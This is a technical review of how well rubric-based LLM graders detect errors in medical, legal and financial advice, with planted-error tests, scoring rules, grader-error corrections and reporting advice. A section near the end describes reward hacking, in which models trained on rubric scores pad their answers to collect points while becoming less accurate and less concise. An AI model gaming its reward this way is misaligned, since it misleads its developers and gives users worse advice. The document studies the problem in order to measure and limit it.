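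Reviewers disagreed mostly about four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and sending people to emergency care unnecessarily. In one answer about hair transplants, the planted error was crediting a correct statistic to an invented study of 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent to the treatment. For the other nine types, reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs.

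### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

| Benchmark | Pairs | Score fell | Stayed the same | Rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500-question sample) | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

For HealthBench, the formula gives 0.311 + 0.577 ÷ 2, or about 0.60. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, so no criterion covers most errors.

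A planted error shouldn't improve an answer, and some of the rises in score are noise from the grader. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark all the HealthBench pairs again, 13% changed outcome, although the overall share of each outcome barely moved. If noise raises scores about as often as it lowers them, subtracting the rises from the falls gives a rough estimate of how many errors the rubrics detected. The estimate is about one in five on HealthBench, one in 11 on LiveMedBench and one in 30 on HealthBench Professional.

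The results on HealthBench varied greatly by type of error. The fourth column of this table shows how often no question-specific criterion was relevant to the planted error, according to the majority vote of three language models. The last column shows how many of the 18 clinical reviews for each type said that the error could change care.

| Planted error | Score fell | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion | Could change care |
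|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: tells someone who needs care to wait | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% | 100% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% | 94% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 0.761 | 47% | 94% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care needlessly | 46.6% | 0.675 | 47% | 72% |
| Missing step or warning | 33.6% | 0.615 | 35% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 0.593 | 41% | 78% |
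| Finding stretched to other patients | 20.3% | 0.552 | 64% | 67% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% | 100% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 0.541 | 79% | 67% |
| Additional diagnosis without support | 19.0% | 0.524 | 80% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% | 50% |

The table leaves out the 13th type, failing to ask for missing information, because it had only six pairs.

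For the last five error types, the scores did no better than chance, allowing for sampling error. According to every review, the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, yet the score usually stayed the same. Invented evidence raised the score in 15.6% of pairs and lowered it only slightly more often. Some criteria may reward an answer for citing research even if the research doesn't exist.

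The error types ranked similarly on the other benchmarks. Only treatment errors, unsafe drugs and missing steps scored above chance on all three benchmarks, and no type scored above 0.7 on LiveMedBench or HealthBench Professional.

### Why a fixed rubric misses them

A rubric can reliably catch an error in a fact only if its author expected that fact to come up. A doctor who writes criteria for a question about chest pain will expect a good answer to mention emergency care, so an answer that advises waiting will probably lose points. But a long answer may give a dozen doses, cutoffs and time limits, and the doctor would have to predict each one. A rubric may also miss invented studies, because nobody can list in advance the ones a model might make up.

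Coverage doesn't explain every miss. Farrow and colleagues also calculated a paired AUROC for individual criteria, which was 0.609 for relevant criteria, 0.541 for HealthBench's shared generic criteria and 0.508 for question-specific criteria unrelated to the error. The 0.609 may be modest partly because "relevant" was defined loosely. For a dosage error, a criterion counted as relevant if it referred to the drug, so "recommends paracetamol" could count even though an answer with the wrong dose would still meet it.

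Adding more criteria doesn't help unless they cover the right facts. HealthBench questions with 16 to 31 criteria had fewer ties than those with two to six, but their paired AUROC was about the same (0.597 against 0.573). When the score changed, it fell 88% of the time on the questions with the fewest criteria and 68% on those with the most. Each extra criterion gives the grader another chance to change a mark for no good reason.

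A controlled experiment supports the same explanation. It used 490 questions from MedHallu, a set of medical research questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. Farrow and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric:

- a handwritten set of 12 generic criteria, such as a requirement to be medically accurate
- criteria that a model called OpenRubrics wrote for each question, under instructions to stick to "universal principles"
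- about 29 criteria per question from a method called RubricHub, most of which named specific facts

Three language models graded the answers. These are the paired AUROCs:

| Grader | Generic | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

With the generic rubric, the result depended heavily on the grader's knowledge. On roughly the hardest third of the questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.397, which means it tended to rate the false answers higher. When the rubric included the facts, the weakest grader did almost as well as the strongest.

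GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the 12 generic criteria. Writing separate criteria for each question is therefore not enough to improve grading, and a capable grader may do better when simply asked to check accuracy than when given vague criteria about the topic.

The researchers then removed every RubricHub criterion that checked a specific fact. On the hardest questions, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria, such as clarity and completeness, often couldn't distinguish a true answer from a false one.

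RubricHub had access to most of the abstract of the study behind each question, and the correct answers came from the conclusions of the same abstracts. A simple program that checked whether the abstract supported an answer did almost as well as the rubrics. Someone writing a rubric for a new medical question usually won't have a text that so nearly contains the answer, so 0.826 is probably optimistic.

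### Two attempted remedies

One remedy is to add a criterion for each type of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 definitions into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the original and altered HealthBench answers.

The other remedy is to check each claim with a web search. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs for which the ordinary rubric had given both versions the same score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims and searched for evidence on each. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the answers and marked it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

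The table shows how often each method flagged the planted error and how often it raised the same flag before the error was planted. For the claim checker, the "before" figure is for the original version of the altered passage.

| Planted error | New criterion: after | New criterion: before | Claim checker: after | Claim checker: before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% | 100% | 54.3% |
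| Treatment error | 61.8% | 0.0% | 97.2% | 61.1% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 30.8% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% | 61.1% | 52.8% |
| Overconfidence | 15.1% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 44.4% |

Small differences between the two methods' results mean little, because the methods were tested on different samples and the claim checker had only about 36 pairs for each type.

The new criterion for invented evidence often penalises answers that cite real studies. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the answers. In one case, its explanation was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also flagged eight of ten real studies from before 2024. GPT-4.1 seems to have been flagging any study it didn't recognise. The false-alarm rate on the original answers was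 probably low because they rarely cited specific studies. With this criterion, a model that correctly cites recent research could lose as many points as one that invents studies.

For overconfidence, the grader had to judge whether the answer claimed more confidence than was warranted. It caught 11 of the 73 planted cases and flagged one of the 73 originals. It did poorly because the criterion doesn't specify how much confidence the evidence warrants. The repaired calf criterion does, but Farrow and colleagues didn't test criteria of that kind, so it isn't known how much they would help.

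The new criteria also did not reliably distinguish one type of error from another. More than half of the answers with a planted treatment error, unsafe drug or needless emergency referral met a criterion for some other type of error. This matters little if the evaluator only wants to lower the score of a bad answer, but it would distort separate totals for hallucination and overconfidence.

The claim checker found far more of the errors that the rubric had missed. But it marked the passage unsupported in 55.3% of the answers before the error was planted, compared with about 78% after. Nobody checked whether the original passages were true, so some of those flags may have been right. Still, if the checker flagged other claims at a similar rate, a typical answer would have about 18 flags, and a reader couldn't tell which one mattered.

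Better sources might reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a claim checker that uses a large collection of medical texts, but it would have split each answer into about 170 claims and needed roughly 300 GB of memory, which was beyond their resources.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planted errors differ from those models make on their own. A real error often brings others with it, as Hagar and colleagues found, and several errors are more likely to trigger a criterion than one. But a real error may also be harder to notice because it fits the rest of the answer better. The test shows whether a rubric responds to a given error, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur or what share of a model's real errors the rubric would catch.

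No clinician verified the original answers, so they may also have contained errors. Both versions of an answer share any such errors, which limits the problem. But if the original already fails the criterion that the planted error would trigger, the planted error can't lower the score any further, and the test counts a tie even though the rubric covers that error.

A harder objection is that a rubric about patient safety could reasonably ignore errors that wouldn't change care. In about a fifth of the clinical reviews, the reviewer said that the planted error wouldn't. The objection is strongest for invented evidence, where reviewers split evenly, and fails for doses and thresholds, where every reviewer said that care could change. A rubric meant to measure hallucination should penalise an invented study whether or not a patient acts on it.

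GPT-4.1 is an old grader, which may explain some of the misses. On a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, it had a paired AUROC of 0.608, compared with 0.619 for the open-weight GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was much better at detecting additional diagnoses (0.780 against 0.512). But all three graders scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on wrong thresholds, as one would expect if the rubric doesn't mention them.

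The choice of model to plant the errors made almost no difference. The model that wrote the original answers mattered more:

| Author of the original answers | Average HealthBench score | Typical length in tokens | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.607 | 492 | 0.608 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.534 | 266 | 0.621 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.185 | 204 | 0.664 |

Errors were harder to catch in answers from higher-scoring models. Those models also wrote longer answers, and length explained roughly 35% to 43% of the difference. The finding is tentative because it comes from only three models, but it suggests that a rubric that worked on last year's answers needs testing again on this year's.

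### Other ways to damage an answer

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers more crudely, using HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted text at random or added irrelevant material, and measured how the score changed as they damaged more of the answer.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered them much less. It often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

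The strong response to reversed sentences is consistent with the results for small planted errors, because reversing many sentences is likely to change some fact that the rubric covers, while changing one dose in a long answer probably won't. A rubric can therefore pass the reversal test and still miss a dangerous number. The weak response to padding is less worrying for measuring hallucination, because an irrelevant sentence may be true.

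*RubricsTree* (2026) presents a rubric system for personal health assistants and compares it with a baseline rubric of general principles on deliberately degraded answers. In most combinations of patient, topic and type of damage, the system scored every degraded answer lower than the original. For one patient's questions about symptoms, the baseline scored the degraded answers higher than the originals. Nearly all the detection rates are multiples of a third, so each combination may have had only three cases. The developers were also testing their own product.

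Another option is to leave the answer unchanged and reverse the criterion. This helps tell a bad grader from a bad rubric, because a relevant criterion certainly exists. If an answer meets "advises seeing a doctor", it should fail "does not advise seeing a doctor". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of open-weight models.

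Those figures may overstate the problem. Mistral-7B, a small and old model, wrote the reversed criteria, and a reversed criterion can easily leave the correct verdict unchanged. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

### Law and finance

No one appears to have published a planted-error test of a rubric for free-text legal or financial advice. The nearest financial test is in *MBABench* (2026), which scores AI agents on spreadsheet tasks. Its developers planted errors in correct spreadsheets to see whether an LLM judge noticed small mistakes, with one kind of error for each quality the judge had to mark. They report that the judge largely agreed with experts. Preparing the criteria, errors and expert labels took five professionals more than 700 hours.

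A spreadsheet has formulas and a reference solution to compare it with, so a judge that does well on spreadsheets may do badly on a question such as "Should I put my savings in this bond?"

Two other financial benchmarks plant errors in documents to test whether models can find them. Evaluators could use the same kinds of errors to test rubrics. *FinVerBench* (2026) changes one figure in a set of company accounts by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Changing a company's debt in an answer by the same percentages would show how large the error has to be before the score falls. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) uses common mistakes identified by experts, such as conflicting clauses and incorrect legal references in contracts, and wrong units in research reports.

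In law, the closest evidence comes from real errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4o marked their answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave every model a higher score than the human examiners did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they listed. This shows that the problem isn't confined to planted errors or medicine. But without a corrected version of each answer, it is hard to tell whether the failure came from the criteria or the grader.

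### A version for a small team

A team with one expert and a small budget can run a useful version of the test on about 50 answers. Farrow and colleagues spent $119 on the LiveMedBench test, or about 4 cents per pair, so running the models should cost far less than the expert's time.

First, the expert reads the 50 answers and corrects any errors, so there is no doubt about whether the originals are sound. Someone who hasn't seen the rubric then makes several copies of each answer and plants one error in each copy. The examples below use the earlier questions about deposits, calf pain and company debt.

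| Fault | Original wording | Wording with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | "A court can award one to three times the deposit" | "A court can award two to five times the deposit" |
| Invented source | "Judges look at how serious the breach was" | The same sentence, with "as the court held in *Pellow v Ashdown Lettings*" |
| Overconfidence | "This may be a pulled muscle, but a clot is possible" | "This is a pulled muscle" |
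| Poor source awareness | "See the debt note in the 2025 annual report" | "See recent market reports" |

The edit should be as small as possible, but it must change the fact everywhere the answer states it. The expert confirms that each error matters, again without looking at the rubric.

The team also needs two controls. Scoring every original answer twice shows how often the score changes for the same answer. Making a harmless change, such as adding a real case that supports the claim, shows whether sound answers also lose marks under the rubric. Without this control, a criterion that flags every unfamiliar source would appear to detect planted errors successfully.

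The grader should mark all the versions in random order, one at a time. The team then counts how often the score falls, stays the same or rises for each type of fault separately, since a good result on false figures could hide a complete failure on invented sources. Fifty pairs per fault give only a rough estimate. If the score falls in 15 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. That is precise enough to show that the rubric misses most errors of that kind, but not to choose between two similar rubrics.

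When the original and altered answers tie, the remedy depends on the cause. If no criterion mentions the altered fact, the team can write one or add a claim check. If a criterion does mention it but the grader marked it wrongly, the team should reword the criterion or try another grader. If the original had already lost the relevant points, the pair can't show whether the rubric catches the error, and the team should leave the pair out.

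After revising the rubric, the team should test it on new errors planted in answers to other questions. Reusing the old errors would mostly show that the rubric now covers errors the team has already seen.

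## Combining the marks and reporting a result

An answer can lose marks for a dangerous error and still get a high score, depending on how the evaluator combines the marks. For example, if a rubric about a painkiller has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that recommends a fatal dose but meets the other nine scores 90% on a simple average.

A weighted average scores an answer by the share of the points it earns. An all-or-nothing pass requires the answer to meet every criterion. An average with disqualifying faults also uses a weighted average, but an answer fails if it has any fault on a short list, such as a dangerous dose.

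| Answer | Weighted average | All-or-nothing pass | Average with disqualifying faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fatal dose but meets the other nine criteria | 90% | Fail | Fail |
| Omits the drug's American name but meets the other nine criteria | 90% | Fail | 90% |

Only the disqualifying rule treats these two answers differently. Giving the dose a heavier weight helps, but the rest of the answer can still make up for a wrong dose. If the dose is worth half the points, an answer that gives a fatal dose and gets everything else right scores 50%, the same as an answer that gives the right dose and nothing else.

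The choice of weights can also change which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example with two travel plans whose pass-or-fail marks stay the same. One plan wins 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, combines partial credit with two stricter rules. A "blocker" is a criterion that an answer must meet to get full credit. A "gate" is a condition that an answer must meet to avoid a total score of zero, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. A medical benchmark could make avoiding dangerous doses a gate and naming the guideline a blocker.

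Experts should choose the gates before they see any answers. They should keep the list short, because each gate is another chance for the grader to fail a sound answer. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of sound answers on each gate, and the mistakes are independent, a grader using ten gates will fail about 40% of sound answers.

### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, which took about four hours each. One question is whether a freight company can stop paying for its leased refrigerated trailers, which have broken down. The lease says that payment is unconditional, and the manufacturer, which gave the only warranty, is bankrupt.

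Each question has 9.4 criteria on average. The attorneys included only criteria that were "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for a correct answer, so an answer that misses one is wrong by their standard. Criteria have weights of 1 to 3, but the weights affect only a secondary, partial-credit score.

The answer must also pass a source check. It fails outright if any cited web address is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority claimed.

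Thirteen models answered the questions using web search, a database of court opinions and tools for reading documents. They also answered without any tools. These are some of the results:

| Model | Passed every check | Average share of points | Passed every check without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
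| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 76.8% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Newer models score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* page with 55.8%. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (November 2026) reports a score of 53.8% for Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its own legal search index.

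Arithmetic explains much of the gap between the two scores. A model that met each of nine criteria 85% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than 23% because its misses tended to occur in the same answers.

Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed a criterion with the top weight, such as the central legal conclusion. These answers made up about 41% of the failures. Another 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed the source check.

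All-or-nothing scores also depend on the length of the rubric. The pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with 13 or more. Questions with long rubrics may be harder, but an evaluator should still be wary of comparing pass rates from benchmarks with different numbers of criteria.

Drozdov and colleagues' benchmark leaves out questions of strategy and judgment that have no objective answer. It is therefore a poor test of overconfidence, which matters most on those questions.

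### The case for partial credit

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion to pass makes sense only if every criterion is necessary. HealthBench gives points for a lot of optional advice, and every model would fail its question about cancer screening under this rule because the criteria conflict.

Partial credit can also distinguish between models that rarely get everything right. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports that pass-or-fail grading would give most of the models it tested similar scores. With partial credit, one group of four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

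A grader's mistakes also affect an average less than an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that answers meet. Perfect answers would average 90%, but if the mistakes were independent, 61% of perfect answers to nine-criterion questions would fail an all-or-nothing test. In practice, mistakes may cluster in the same answers. The judge for Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4, agreed with a majority of three attorneys on 87% of whole answers, about the same as on single criteria, though this test had only 45 answers.

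The best way to combine the marks depends partly on who will use the answer. A lawyer can add a missing authority, but a tenant may not notice that anything is missing. For advice to the public, the best default is usually to average the marks but disqualify answers with any of a few faults, as long as the evaluator also publishes how many answers had each of those faults.

### The same total with opposite faults

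Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Each answer starts with 20 points and loses 8 for each type of fault it contains.

| Answers with the fault | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 22 | 3 |
| Overconfidence | 3 | 22 |
| Poor source awareness | 5 | 5 |
| Average score | 88% | 88% |

If two models both score 88% overall, neither the developer nor the user can tell from the scores that the models have different faults. Model A often gets facts wrong but words them cautiously, while model B usually gets facts right but presents guesses, such as a likely diagnosis, as settled. Model A may need better information, and model B needs to express more doubt.

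An all-or-nothing pass has the same problem. On the question about the trailers, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities that all passed the source check, but it failed because it missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria but failed because it cited no authority.

LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal assignments run by Artificial Analysis, shows why a separate fault rate is useful. An answer gets full credit only if it meets every requirement and makes no important claim that the documents don't support. According to OpenAI, Astra for Law got full credit on 20.8% of assignments and averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment. That is about four hallucinations in total, so nearly all of its 95 failures must have come from unmet requirements. A reader who saw only the full-credit rate might assume that Astra hallucinated on most assignments.

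### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Each fault rate also depends on how well the grader detects the fault. If the grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the grader catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

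Suppose two graders each flag 16% of a model's answers as hallucinated:

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught | 60% | 90% |
| False alarms on sound answers | 5% | 12% |
| Observed rate | 16% | 16% |
| Estimated true rate | 20% | About 5% |

For the lenient grader, the calculation is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.55 = 0.20. To check this, suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are faulty. The lenient grader catches 120 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 sound ones, which gives 160 flags, or 0.16 of all answers. For the strict grader, the same number of flags implies about 51 faulty answers. It catches 46 of them and wrongly flags 114 sound ones, so most of its flags are false alarms.

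Uncorrected rates also make models look more alike than they are. The observed difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the lenient grader, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 11 points.

Published error rates may need converting before they go into the formula. For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 7.0%. These add up to its total rate of disagreement with the attorneys, so they must be shares of all 341 marks. The attorneys judged 32.3% of the criteria unmet, so GPT-5.4 marked about 17% of the unmet criteria as met (5.6 ÷ 32.3) and about 10% of the met criteria as unmet (7.0 ÷ 67.7).

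### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the grader is barely better than chance, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero. If a grader catches 60% of faults but also flags half of the sound answers, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points.

The formula can also give an impossible result, such as an estimated true rate of −2.6% if the strict grader flagged only 10% of answers. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the false-alarm rate was measured on a different kind of answer and doesn't apply to these.

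A less obvious problem arises when the grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two small models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates using Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
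|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so using the same error rates for both made the result even less accurate. PPI++ starts with a model's accuracy on a sample of answers marked by people, then adjusts it based on how the judge's marks on the full test differ from its marks on the sample. The PPI++ estimates put the right model ahead, but the lead was about three times too large.

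The same thing could happen with medical or legal advice. A judge that mistakes hedges for errors would have a higher false-alarm rate for a cautious model than for a blunt one. Experts should therefore mark a sample of answers from each model. If the judge is poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

### Few questions and related claims

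The usual 95% interval for a fault rate is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of answers)

This interval is too narrow when there are few answers. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It is useless when the observed rate is zero. If a model makes no serious errors in 50 answers, the formula gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never make one.

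Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. When there are no errors in *n* answers, the upper end of the Wilson interval is:

1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²)

For 50 answers, this is about 7%, so an AI with a perfect record on 50 questions could still make a serious error in about one answer out of 14.

The grader's error rates are uncertain too. Suppose we estimate the lenient grader's rates from 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, and it then flags 160 of 1,000 new answers. The interval around the observed 16% is about 14% to 18%. Lee and colleagues' method includes the uncertainty in the grader's rates and gives an interval of about 10% to 28% around the corrected 20%. Having experts mark more answers, especially sound ones, would narrow this interval more than having the grader mark another 10,000, which would barely change it. The false-alarm rate contributes most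 of the uncertainty here, and it is estimated from the sound answers.

Counting claims instead of answers can create a false sense of precision. Fifty answers with eight claims each contain 400 claims, but errors cluster within answers, as Hagar and colleagues found. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard adjustment for grouped data, called the design effect:

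design effect = 1 + ρ × (*B* − 1)

Here *B* is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how similar the results are within an answer, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. With eight claims per answer and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the 400 claims give about as much information as 129 independent ones. If 10% are hallucinated, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5.

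The adjustment can be larger in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. In Legal Research Bench, the 13 models tended to fail the same questions (ρ = 0.40), so Drozdov and colleagues resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals when they pooled the models to compare areas of law.

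When two models answer the same questions, the useful evidence for comparing them comes from the questions that one passed and the other failed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Only two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking differed clearly.

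### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them with a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may then learn to earn points in ways that don't help the reader, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics for medical questions. A panel of three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

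| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% were for avoiding errors or other faults. HealthBench's points are more evenly split, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

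Factual correctness may have fallen mainly because the model learned to write more, not because its claims became less reliable. The rating scale counts errors, and answers nearly tripled in length. As answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. The longer answers are still bad for a patient, who has more false claims to read and a harder time finding the useful advice.

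Undeserved points are more common with a weak judge. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring during training, the share of newly earned points that the whole panel considered undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

How the marks are combined matters in training too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that deleting an answer's key recommendation lowered its score by 0.9 points on average, while naming one more item from the rubric raised it by 7.3. Training the model on the sum of the points lowered its score on the physician-agreed criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When the model earned points only for completing a whole group of related criteria, it scored 34.9, still well below its score before this training.

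In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a full set of criteria scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions kept out of training, compared with 34.9% for one trained with only the essential criteria. The reusable criteria in *Health-SCORE* worked better for training than several other kinds of rubric, and the advantage held on CSEDB, a medical benchmark with different data, tasks and rubric categories.

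These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out the trade-off, because both studies measured success with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32, while the panel's overall rating fell. The result on CSEDB is more persuasive, since a model can't do well there just by learning patterns specific to HealthBench.

The clearest benefit of rubric training is outside medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges with no rubric almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks, but usually preferred the untrained one on medical questions. In medicine, a higher rubric score is therefore weak evidence of better advice unless the answers also do better on a separate check of their claims. None of these studies tested legal or financial advice.

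*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step of training, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. Evaluators can protect a test more simply by keeping most of its questions private, as Drozdov and colleagues did when they published only five of their 413 questions.

### What a report must state

A reader needs these details to interpret a result:

| Item | What to state |
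|---|---|
| Questions | How many there are, where they came from, which fields they cover and how many times the model answered each |
| Model | The exact version, the date of the test, the prompt and the reasoning setting |
| Search | Whether web search was on, and which other tools the model had |
| Rubric | The full text, the weights, any disqualifying faults and the formula for the total. If the rubric is private, a representative sample |
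| Graders | Their qualifications, or the judge's version and prompt, and how many graders marked each answer |
| Grader errors | The miss rate and false-alarm rate for each fault, the number of expert-marked answers behind them and whether the results are corrected |
| Faults | Separate rates for hallucination, overconfidence and poor source awareness, each with an interval and a clear unit, such as claims or answers |

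Search needs its own line because access to tools can change the result completely, as it did in Legal Research Bench.

Zhu also recommends giving the grader's error rates for each criterion. The report should say how often the score fell when the evaluator planted errors, and whether the developer is known to have trained the model on the same or a similar rubric.

For the lenient grader, the part of a report about hallucination could read:

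> From 2 to 6 November 2026, the model answered 1,000 questions from UK patients about their medicines, once each, with web search on. The judge found at least one hallucinated claim in 160 answers (16%). In a separate sample of the model's answers marked by pharmacists, the judge caught 60 of 100 faulty answers and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 sound ones. Correcting for these mistakes gives an estimated rate of 20% (95% interval: 10% to 28%).
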